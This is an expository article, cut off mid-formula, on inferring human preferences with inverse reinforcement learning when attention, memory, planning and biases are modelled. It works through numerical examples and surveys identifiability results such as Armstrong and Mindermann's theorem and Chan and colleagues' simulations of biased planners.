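# Modelling human attention, memory, planning and motor response in order to infer preferences

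## Why does inferring what people want require a model of how they think?

Preference inference means using a person's actions, choices or judgements to estimate what they want. Economists do it when they work out from car sales how buyers would respond to a new tax. Engineers do it when they build a navigation app, a film recommender or an AI assistant that should serve its users' wishes without a written list of them. The observer, whether a researcher or a program, has only a record of behaviour, and behaviour depends on more than wants. People miss some options, forget some facts, think only a few steps ahead, and sometimes slip when they act. An observer who leaves attention and memory out of the account is assuming that both are perfect.

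An observer who misjudges what people know, remember or notice can misread what they want. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know the opening hours must find another motive, and may conclude that the person likes walks. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting and resetting login passwords. An observer who sees only the key-presses might infer that the person wants to reset passwords. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, give the example of someone who picks the best item on the first page of web search results without seeing the one they would have liked most, which is on page two. Similarly, a firm with an unpopular product needs to know whether customers dislike it or have never noticed it, because the remedies differ.

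### The parts of the problem

A reward function represents preferences by giving each state or outcome a number, such as 3 for a thriller, 1 for a comedy and 0 for a documentary. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, such as a 90% chance of taking an umbrella when the sky is grey. The behaviour model, which some papers call a planner, is the assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For example, a behaviour model might assume that diners order the dish they like best among those they remember from the menu. This model also needs the share of the menu that a diner forgets. That share is a cognitive parameter, meaning a number that describes a capacity rather than a preference. Another is the number of moves a chess player looks ahead. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call the step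 from wants to actions a forward model and the step back an inverse model. The inverse model contains the forward model, so an error in the forward model carries over into the inverse model.

For decisions that follow one another, researchers usually start from the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the person sees the state of the world in full. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next, and a discount factor, here γ, that shrinks later rewards. On a drive home along familiar roads, the states are junctions, the actions are turns, and the reward is minus the minutes that each stretch takes. The value of a turn is what it yields at once plus what the best continuation yields afterwards:

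Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states and the maximum over the next actions.

The person often cannot see the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), they act on a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible states, and revise it with each observation. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) uses the example of searching for a misplaced phone. A glance at an empty kitchen table lowers the probability that the phone is in the kitchen and raises the probability that it is somewhere else. But the searcher's memory of earlier glances may have decayed, and the paper models that decay with a parameter, θ. A forgetful searcher then looks in odd places, which is sensible given their mistaken belief.

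Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function from observed sequences of actions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A program could simply copy the drivers, but a reward function still applies when the roads change, whereas a copied habit may not.

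That advantage depends on having the right reward function, and good predictions do not guarantee that the reward function is right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who believes this person just enjoys boring tasks predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

No real person always takes the best option, so IRL also needs a rule for stray choices. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

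P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all available actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they choose the best action almost every time. Someone who values tea at 2 and coffee at 1 orders tea 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people choose perfectly, but for reasons the observer can only partly see, such as a passing desire for coffee. Bayesian versions of IRL instead treat the apparent randomness in people's choices as error. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether an unexpected choice reflects what someone wants or a mistake.

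Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that Boltzmann rationality also does not account for learning. A film viewer who doesn't yet know they love thrillers will sample many genres, so their early choices are a poor guide to what they turn out to like.

The last term, the posterior, is the set of probabilities an observer assigns to hypotheses after taking the data into account. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee", and knows that the drinker orders their favourite 73% of the time. Each order of tea multiplies the odds on "prefers tea" by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. After three orders of tea, the posterior probability of "prefers tea" is about 95%.

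### Where the idea came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and leaving mental states out of economics. On this view, a person who takes x when y is available has revealed a preference for x. According to the entry *Preferences* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal was highly influential, but economists have largely not adopted it in its radical form. One objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. A student's choice of university course, for example, depends on what they think it will lead to, though picking one sweet over another may show a taste directly. Masatlioglu and colleagues add that inferring preference from choice assumes the chooser considered every option. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed a similar problem in computer science, that of extracting a reward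 function from observed, optimal behaviour. Assuming that behaviour is optimal raises the same difficulty as Samuelson's proposal, because what people choose also depends on what they believe and which options they consider.

The third source is research on the limits of human thinking. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people are boundedly rational, since no finite mind can work through every option and consequence. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists documented the shortcuts people use and the biases that result. One drawback, according to Ho and Griffiths, is that each shortcut or bias is specific to particular situations, and nobody can be sure which shortcut will dominate in a new one.

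Computational rationality is an attempt to restore the generality. On this view, people behave as well as they can given their cognitive limits, goals and environment, so a researcher who can write down the limits can derive the behaviour, even in situations nobody has yet observed. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of how people make sense of explanations from AI systems, describes this approach as treating departures from textbook rationality as adaptive trade-offs rather than errors. This is a strong claim. It replaces the assumption that people maximise reward with the assumption that they maximise reward under limits the researcher has listed correctly, so a missing limit can still mislead the observer.

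The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports arguments that economists, for their own purposes, often have good reason to treat the causes of choice as a black box. That seems right for forecasting total demand under familiar conditions. It works less well for an assistant meant to help one person. Someone may stay away from a restaurant because they dislike it or because they forgot about it, and a reminder might be welcome only in the second case. Rawat and Rust note, however, that relatively little work adapts inverse reinforcement learning to people who are not perfect optimisers, even though humans cannot be perfect optimisers if the game-playing program AlphaZero beats all of them.

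### Averaging over what the observer does not know

Write R for a reward function, θ for the cognitive parameters and D for the observed behaviour. A behaviour model supplies P(D | R, θ), the probability of that behaviour from a person with those wants and those limits. The observer rarely knows θ. The remedy is to average over its possible values, weighting each by how probable it is:

P(D | R) = Σ P(D | R, θ) × P(θ | R)

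The sum runs over all values of θ and becomes an integral when θ is continuous. Multiplying the result by the prior probability of R and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior P(R | D).

An observer who assumes perfect memory also uses this formula, but puts all the weight on a single value of θ. Most researchers who spread the weight over several values simplify the formula by replacing P(θ | R) with P(θ), which assumes that a person's limits are independent of what they want. For example, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe a person by a utility function, a set of beliefs, a type of planning, a strength of discounting and a level of noise, give each an independent prior, and infer all of them together. The independence assumption can be false. People may forget a restaurant because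 they never cared for it, and then the forgetting is evidence about their taste.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make the same separation for language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They fit one set of numbers for what a model values in a social dilemma and another for how it decides, including how heavily it discounts the future and how often it plans only one step ahead. The joint fit predicted unseen choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning. This result supports the method but doesn't show how well it works on people, since the subjects were language models.

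### Ten lunches

A person eats lunch at restaurant B eight times and at restaurant A twice. When they remember A, they go to whichever of the two they prefer with probability 0.95, and when they forget A, they go to B. An observer initially thinks they are equally likely to prefer either restaurant.

We first assume that memory is perfect. Someone who prefers B then eats at B with probability 0.95 and at A with probability 0.05, and these probabilities are reversed for someone who prefers A. Each lunch at B multiplies the odds on "prefers B" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each lunch at A divides them by 19. If the odds start even, eight lunches at B and two at A bring them to 19⁶ to 1, or about 47 million to 1, for "prefers B".

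Now suppose the observer knows that this person forgets A on 80% of days. Someone who prefers A eats there only if they remember it and then choose it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and they eat at B with probability 0.81. For someone who prefers B, the probabilities are 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and 0.99. A lunch at A is still 19 times as likely for someone who prefers A, because forgetting reduces both probabilities by the same factor. A lunch at B is now only weak evidence of preferring B, because it is only 0.99/0.81 ≈ 1.22 times as likely for someone who does. The two lunches at A contribute a factor of 19² = 361 in favour of "prefers A", the eight lunches at B contribute a factor of 1.22⁸, or about 5, against it, and the data favour "prefers A" by about 72 to 1.

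Depending on what the observer assumes about memory, the same ten lunches make it nearly certain that the person prefers A or nearly certain that they prefer B. The reversal would occur even with a better memory than in this example, since the odds favour A once the forgetting rate passes about 44%. An observer who assumes perfect memory cannot correct the error by allowing for more noise. Lowering the 0.95 to 0.8 or 0.6 weakens the case for B, but any figure above one half still favours B. This is because Boltzmann noise moves every choice closer to 50/50, whereas forgetting A always sends the person to B. The observer's problem is called misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed behaviour model and the process that produced the data. How large the resulting errors are in realistic tasks has to be measured.

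An observer who does not know which memory hypothesis is true can give each a probability of one half and apply the averaging formula. The table shows the probability of the ten lunches, in the order they happened, under each combination.

| | Always remembers A | Forgets A on 80% of days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 0.05⁸ × 0.95² ≈ 0.00000000004 | 0.81⁸ × 0.19² ≈ 0.00669 | 0.00334 |
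| Prefers B | 0.95⁸ × 0.05² ≈ 0.00166 | 0.99⁸ × 0.01² ≈ 0.00009 | 0.00088 |

The posterior for "prefers A" is 0.00334 / (0.00334 + 0.00088), or about 79%, much lower than the 98.6% given by odds of 72 to 1. Nearly all the remaining probability comes from one alternative explanation, in which the person prefers B, remembers A perfectly well and went there twice anyway.

The observer could resolve most of the uncertainty about what the person prefers without watching more lunches, by testing their memory. One such test is to ask them to list the restaurants near the office. If the answers raise the odds that the person is forgetful from 1:1 to 19:1, the posterior probability that they prefer A rises to 97%. Equally strong evidence of a good memory would lower it to 17%. In this example, a wrong assumption about memory reversed the inferred preference, uncertainty about memory weakened the inference,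 and a separate memory test made a confident inference possible again.

Evans and colleagues describe a similar case that involves temptation instead of forgetting. Their simulated diner passes a donut shop on the way to a vegetarian café and stops there in two episodes out of three. The behaviour model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, so a nearby donut can outweigh a better meal further away. When k was inferred along with the diner's preferences, the posterior probability that the diner prefers the café was 0.59. Without discounting, the model inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

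A figure of 0.59 is modest support and is based on three episodes, but people appear to reason in the same way. Evans and colleagues showed 120 participants similar paths, after two earlier episodes that suggested that the diner liked the café. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the diner had given in to temptation or taken a detour to avoid it.

The lunches can also be used to infer how often the person forgets, rather than what they prefer. If the observer already knows that the person prefers A, two visits in ten suggest a forgetting rate of about 79%, because 0.21 × 0.95 is roughly 0.2. Zhu and colleagues make a similar inference in simulations where the goal is known, recovering the memory parameter from fewer than 100 steps of behaviour. Success at inferring either a person's limits or their preferences when the other is known does not show that anyone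 can infer both at once.

The 79% posterior did come from inferring both at once, but it also depended on considering only two forgetting rates and fixing the chance of picking the favourite at 0.95. Suppose the observer has to estimate that chance too. A person who prefers B, never forgets A and picks the favourite four times in five will eat at A on one day in five. So will a person who prefers A, picks the favourite 95% of the time and forgets A on 79% of days. Even ten thousand lunches would not let the observer tell them apart. The preference is then not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one value for it. Masatlioglu and colleagues note the general problem that, with no restriction on what a person might overlook, any pattern of choices fits any preference.

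## Can behaviour alone tell a cognitive limit from a preference?

The record of lunches could not distinguish a forgetful person who likes A from a less consistent person who likes B. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that even an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation cannot rule out any reward function without assuming something about how that person turns wants into actions. More surprisingly, they claim that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data, doesn't help here.

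### Ambiguities that are harmless or curable

IRL was already known to be ambiguous. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) sort the older kinds of ambiguity by whether an experimenter can remove them. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, never changes which actions are best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Amin and Singh call this harmless ambiguity representational unidentifiability.

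Amin and Singh use the term experimental unidentifiability for cases where an agent hasn't been observed in enough informative situations. A mouse that always runs to a corner containing both food and shelter may want either one. If the experimenter moves the shelter to another corner, the mouse's next run shows which it wants more. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads needs only a small number of such experiments to recover the reward function as fully as possible.

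Boltzmann-rational behaviour in a single environment leaves a different gap. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021), shows that two reward functions r and r′ produce the same policy exactly when they differ by a term of this form:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

Here Φ can be any bounded function that gives each state a number. The extra term raises the total value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the person has no reason to choose differently. More data from the same environment therefore cannot determine Φ. Observing people in several environments, or with several discount factors, can reduce this ambiguity, according to work that *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reviews.

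All these results assume a known model of behaviour. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally, and the lecture note assumes a Boltzmann rule with a known discount factor. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what can still be inferred about preferences without any such assumption.

### Five readings of one policy

A behaviour model M maps a reward function R to a policy π, so that M(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to infer both M and R. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward function, some behaviour model produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a model that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. They compare the result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In the averaging formula, P(D | R) has no value until someone assigns probabilities to the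 behaviour models.

In a small example, restaurant A sometimes puts a sign on the pavement, and a person eats at A on days with the sign and at restaurant B on days without it. The table gives five pairs that each produce exactly this behaviour.

| Reading | Behaviour model | Rewards with the sign out | Rewards with no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | Picks the best restaurant they remember, and remembers A only when the sign is out | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 0 |
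| Indifferent | Goes to A with the sign and B without it, whatever the rewards | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | A: −1, B: 0 | A: 0, B: −1 |
| Forgetful, negated | Picks the worst restaurant they remember, and remembers A only when the sign is out | A: −1, B: 0 | A: −1, B: 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent pair encodes the whole policy in the behaviour model and has an empty reward function. The other two encode the whole policy in the reward function, so the behaviour model does almost nothing.

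Flipping two signs in the top row gives the bottom row. For any behaviour model M, Armstrong and Mindermann define −M as the model that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−M)(R) = M(−R). Putting −R into −M therefore gives M(R), the original policy. This means a person who likes A and chooses well among the restaurants they remember acts exactly like a person who dislikes A and always picks the worst one they remember.

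An assistant that took over the lunch bookings would need to know which row is right. On days without the sign, it should book A for the forgetful person and B for the greedy one. For the anti-greedy person, it should book the opposite of whatever they choose, and for the person in the bottom row, it should never book A.

Regret is the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result of Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. This is because R and −R are both still candidates. Take the R for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and call the distance L. A policy that falls short of the best by x under R falls short by at least L − x under −R, and x and L − x cannot both be less than L/2.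 Suppose lunches are worth between −1 and 1. If the assistant books lunch A, the person could lose 2 points, because they might value A at −1 and B at 1. If it tossed a coin instead, they would still lose 1 point on average.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Hardly anyone would believe the lower four rows of the table, and one natural reason is that they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test that reason using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. By this measure, the degenerate pairs are always within a few instructions of the simplest pair that fits the policy. Suppose the shortest program for a person's entire policy is a million bits long. No pair that fits the policy can be much shorter, because adding the brief instruction "apply M to R" to the pair produces the policy. The indifferent pair needs the million-bit program plus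 instructions to ignore the reward and to set every reward to zero. The greedy pair needs the same program plus an instruction to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

This argument requires a programming language that can express those instructions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation had a one-letter name, but they would have to know the true explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count both running time and length. The indifferent pair does well on those too, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring M and R to be equally complicated isn't enough either, because an observer could meet that requirement by using the indifferent reading in half of all situations and the greedy reading in the other half.

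To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be more complicated than the degenerate ones. This is the weaker part of their case, and they offer it as a conjecture. They point out that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In anchoring experiments, for example, people offer more for goods after thinking about a high but irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple recipe for separating wants from errors.

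These are good reasons to think that the sensible pair is complicated, but they don't show that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. If brains produce behaviour by combining something like wants with something like limits, the shortest program may do so too. The degenerate pairs, which have to include that program, would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair.

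The argument from negation survives this objection, because flipping two signs adds almost nothing to the length of any pair, sensible or not. Even a small difference in length could matter if each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, since ten bits would then amount to odds of about 1,000 to 1. But which version has the extra bits depends on the programming language, which seems a poor basis for deciding whether someone likes or dislikes a restaurant. In a language whose basic search command finds the smallest number instead of the largest, the negated pair could be the shorter one.

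### What psychology rules out

Theorem 1 allows any behaviour model, including many that no psychologist would consider. Suppose instead that the observer assumes that people pick the best restaurant they remember, that they never forget B, that the sign reminds them of A, and that the sign does not change how much anyone likes the food. Then only the top row of the table remains possible. This person chose A when they had both restaurants in mind, so they prefer A and must have forgotten it on the other days. The last assumption restricts the reward function, and without it the greedy row would also remain possible.

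Even within a narrow family of models, behaviour may not reveal enough about an agent's preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, analyse agents that discount the future non-exponentially, for example hyperbolically, as psychologists often find people do. They show that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about such an agent's rewards to identify the best policy for it.

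Different plausible combinations of preferences and biases can also produce the same behaviour. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, Armstrong imagines an auction in which a bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30. Before each bid, the announcer mentions either 60, which raises the bid by €10 through anchoring, or 0, which lowers it by €10. The bidder therefore offers €50 or €30 for milk and €40 or €20 for dark. A second bidder has the opposite taste, valuing dark at €40 and milk at €30. The announcer describes milk chocolate as "sweet", which adds €10 to this bidder's offers, and dark chocolate as "sour", which takes €10 off. With the same anchoring, this bidder makes the same four bids. A third bidder prefers milk and has no biases, but gets €10 worth of pleasure from naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. That bidder also makes the same four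 bids.

An experimenter could change the label on the dark chocolate from "sour" to "full-bodied". Bids should rise if the word had been holding them down. Armstrong objects that this test relies on knowing which words have unpleasant associations, without which an observer could explain any result by adding another reward, such as a taste for chocolate with an appealing description. The objection is logically correct, but few empirical sciences could meet the standard it sets. Relabelling the chocolate is informative once an observer has chosen a family of models, though it can't show whether someone who enjoys chocolate more under a nicer name has a bias or a preference.

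### Looking inside the process

The theorem also assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which seeing how the agent reaches its decision would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting as if he does. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but the rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read its code to see whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low.

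Reading the code this way works only if a variable named "chance of winning" really stands for the chance of winning. Brains have no variable names, so a researcher has to work out what each signal means. Sometimes even complete knowledge of the mechanism doesn't settle the question. In *Humans have no values*, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another button instead. That is its entire program, yet he finds three plausible reward functions for it. The switch could be seen as changing the agent's tastes, giving it an order it wants to obey, or interfering with it.

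Even a scanner that located the brain's reward signal perfectly would miss much of what people say they want. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable for the purposes of learning. It includes food and some kinds of social contact, but not ice cream, books or particular friendships, which people have to learn to value.

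Asking the person to list the restaurants near the office looks more promising. If they leave out A on a day without the sign, an observer can conclude that they forgot it only by assuming that they were trying to give a full answer. The list is also behaviour, so the indifferent reading can explain it by adding "leaves A off the list" to the policy. Interpreting gaze requires a similar assumption, since people may fail to look at a sign because they missed it or because they are avoiding it. Still, evidence from outside the choice lets an observer replace a doubtful assumption, such as "people never forget a restaurant", with one that hardly anyone would dispute, such as "people usually try to answer a harmless question".

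### Assumptions borrowed from human judgement

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong calls an assumption of this kind normative if it can distinguish between pairs (M, R) that produce the same policy, which no observation can do. Another post with the same title gives the example of assuming that people's stated regrets are accurate. Suppose the person eats at B and later says, "I wish I'd remembered A." An observer who trusts the remark can reject the explanation that the person loathes A. A stubborn observer could still propose that the person chooses badly but speaks truthfully, or the reverse. Such mixtures are more complicated, however, so once the observer assumes that stated regrets are accurate, favouring simpler explanations starts to help.

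In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong proposes basing such assumptions on how people already interpret one another. Most people agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. He attributes this agreement to evolution, which gave people similar mental machinery for judging others and themselves. He would have an AI system assume that one person's view of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about them.

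People's judgements of each other are a sensible place to start, but they vary and may be biased. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which people changed their minds about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational. Psychologists have also long reported a correspondence bias, a tendency to explain an action by the person's character or attitudes even when the situation left them little choice. A system that copied this habit might attribute the lunches at B to taste rather than forgetting. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) dispute that the classic experiments show an error, arguing that earlier researchers compared people's judgements with the wrong benchmark. Until that dispute is settled, it is unclear whether a system should copy people's judgements or correct them.

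Another reply questions whether the negated pair describes anything that could exist. A reader called Veedrac objected that even if simplicity does not separate two formulas, it may still separate two physical people, one who pursues good outcomes competently and one who pursues bad outcomes with perfectly inverted competence. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, answers that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation people adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He says it feels like a fact because people adopt it so readily towards each other. On his view, an AI system could predict human behaviour perfectly and conclude that humans are fully rational without being wrong.

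Their disagreement depends on what a preference is. If it is a state of the brain that guides planning and changes with experience, a good enough theory of the brain should be able to find it, and Veedrac's objection has force. If it is an interpretation, neuroscience alone will not be enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives some support to doubts about the brain-state view, since it argues that people construct preferences and that some of their values are hard to compare on a single scale. Designers can't wait for an answer, because on either view someone has to decide which parts of the process an assistant should serve and which it should help people overcome. It is better to write that decision down than to leave it implicit in the choice of model.

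### Impatience, habit and effort

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong compares three reasons for paying more for one box of chocolates than for another. Almost everyone calls the difference a bias if the buyer has just heard a high number, and a preference if one box tastes better. If one seller is polite and the other is rude, he expects people to disagree about which it is. Impatience, habit and dislike of effort are more like this third case, because people can disagree about whether they are biases or preferences.

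A donut is worth 6, and a café meal three steps further on is worth 10. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, a diner at the donut shop compares 6 with 10/4 = 2.5 and buys the donut. Ten steps earlier, the same diner would have compared 6/11 ≈ 0.55 with 10/14 ≈ 0.71 and planned to go to the café. A diner who discounts exponentially at γ = 0.8 values the meal at only 5.12 from the donut shop, and prefers the donut from any distance. This impatience is consistent, so an observer has little reason to call it an error. The hyperbolic diner's preference reverses, but an observer can't tell from the reversal alone whether the earlier plan or the later purchase expresses what the diner wants.

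*What are biases, anyway?* quotes a well-known definition from a paper on libertarian paternalism, in which preferences are what people would choose with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control". Under this definition, the plan would reflect the diner's preference. But applying it requires deciding what counts as a lack of self-control, and the post warns that the definition becomes circular if that means "whatever leads people away from their preferences". The diner's own regret could resolve the circularity, provided that the observer trusts it.

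Habit raises the possibility that a person has no single reward function. Someone who has moved house and still drives towards the old address is clearly making a mistake, and will turn round when a passenger points it out. But someone who has taken the same slow road for twenty years may carry on even when told it is slow. Butlin notes that psychologists widely accept that people learn values through several systems, and that if these work from different rewards, a person has no unique reward function. An observer who always treats habit as a cognitive limit assumes that deliberate planning shows what people want and routine does not.

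Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues study a principle of charity, which suggests a more cautious default. Under this principle, nobody should judge a person irrational without an empirically justified account of what that person is doing when they break the supposed rule. There is such an account for the wrong turn after moving house, because the driver's immediate correction shows it was a mistake. There is none for the slow road, so a charitable observer would treat it as a preference until evidence suggested otherwise.

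Effort is even harder to classify, because the same number can represent either a preference or a limit. Suppose someone examines 5 of 40 phone contracts and picks the best of the 5. A researcher can explain this by assuming a penalty c for each contract examined. If c is part of the reward function, the person dislikes comparing contracts and stopped at a sensible point. If c is part of the behaviour model, it describes a limit that kept them from a better deal. Both versions predict the same choice. An assistant that compares all 40 contracts for the person does well under either version, since it finds the better deal and spares them the effort. The classification matters if the assistant instead urges them to read another 15 contracts themselves, which may help someone with a limit but annoys someone who would rather be doing something else.

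## How much does a wrong model of cognition distort the inferred preferences?

Every behaviour model is wrong somewhere, so an observer needs to know how much a given error distorts the inferred preferences. In the example of the ten lunches, a wrong assumption about memory reversed the inferred preference, but that person had only two restaurants to choose from. To measure the distortion in larger tasks, a researcher has to compare the inferred reward function with the true one, which is unknown for real people. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argue that asking people about their preferences doesn't solve this, because the researcher would have to know which biases affect their answers. They therefore simulate people whose rewards and biases they chose themselves. Most other evidence on the question also comes from simulated people or from mathematical proofs.

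### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman update, a standard way of computing the values in an MDP:

V_new(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V_old(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of the best action in state s. A program starts with V = 0 everywhere and repeats the update until the values stop changing. Each update takes into account rewards one step further ahead. Suppose a walker earns a reward of 10 on the last step of a three-step path, and γ is 0.9. The position just before the last step is worth 10 after one update, the position before that is worth 9 after two, and the start of the path is worth 8.1 after three.

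A rational person in this framework acts on the finished calculation. A biased person acts on the same calculation with one part altered.

| Part of the update | Alteration | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Average the actions, giving better ones more weight | Random error (Boltzmann rationality) |
| Transition probabilities | Raise each to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
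| Transition probabilities | Give more weight to good outcomes, or to bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Compress large gains and losses, and multiply losses by c | Loss aversion and insensitivity to scale |
| Sum of present and future reward | Count the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discount factor | Lower γ | Short-sightedness |
| Number of updates | Stop after h updates | Short-sightedness with a fixed horizon |
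| Form of discounting | Divide by a term that grows with future value | Hyperbolic discounting |

Each alteration has a cognitive parameter that sets its strength. For example, when one such parameter, n, is 2, a person whose plan works 80% of the time acts as if it worked 94% of the time.

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated people acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the observer computed the exact posterior over all 64 candidates, so there was no approximation error. The score was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true candidate, so lower is better. An observer who gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores about 4.2, and one who gives the true candidate a 50% chance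 scores about 0.7.

### When inference is worse than none

Chan and colleagues first gave the observer the correct bias, and then made it treat everyone as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This change worsened inference by far more than inference varied across correctly modelled biases. In some cases, the observer would have scored better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior.

Inferring preferences with the wrong model can be worse than not inferring them at all, because the observer can become confident in the wrong answer. With two candidates, moving from even odds to 99% confidence in the false one raises the log loss from 0.7 to 4.6. Chan and colleagues show how this happens on a small grid of ice with holes to avoid and two rewards whose sizes the observer doesn't know. A person who plans only four steps ahead walks to the nearby reward because the distant one is too far away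 for them to consider. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational therefore concludes that the two rewards meet this condition, when the person may want the distant one far more.

Log loss heavily penalizes confident errors, so a very poor score doesn't always mean that an assistant would make very poor decisions. For example, an assistant can be badly wrong about how much someone likes tea and still bring them the right drink.

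In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer who got the type slightly wrong also did better than the Boltzmann observer. This was true when the simulated people stopped looking ahead after a fixed number of steps but the observer assumed they discounted the future steeply, and when the two kinds of short-sightedness were swapped. These results suggest that modelling a person as planning only a few steps ahead can help even if the exact number of steps is unknown.

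### Why a biased person can reveal more than a rational one

Chan and colleagues found that, when the observer knew the bias exactly and had enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which a simulated person revealed more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one did. They had expected rational people to reveal the most. In the 30-step runs, optimism helped most, followed by altered transition probabilities at n = 0.1, a setting that describes someone who underestimates their control.

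The explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much an observer's uncertainty about the reward function R falls on learning the policy π:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

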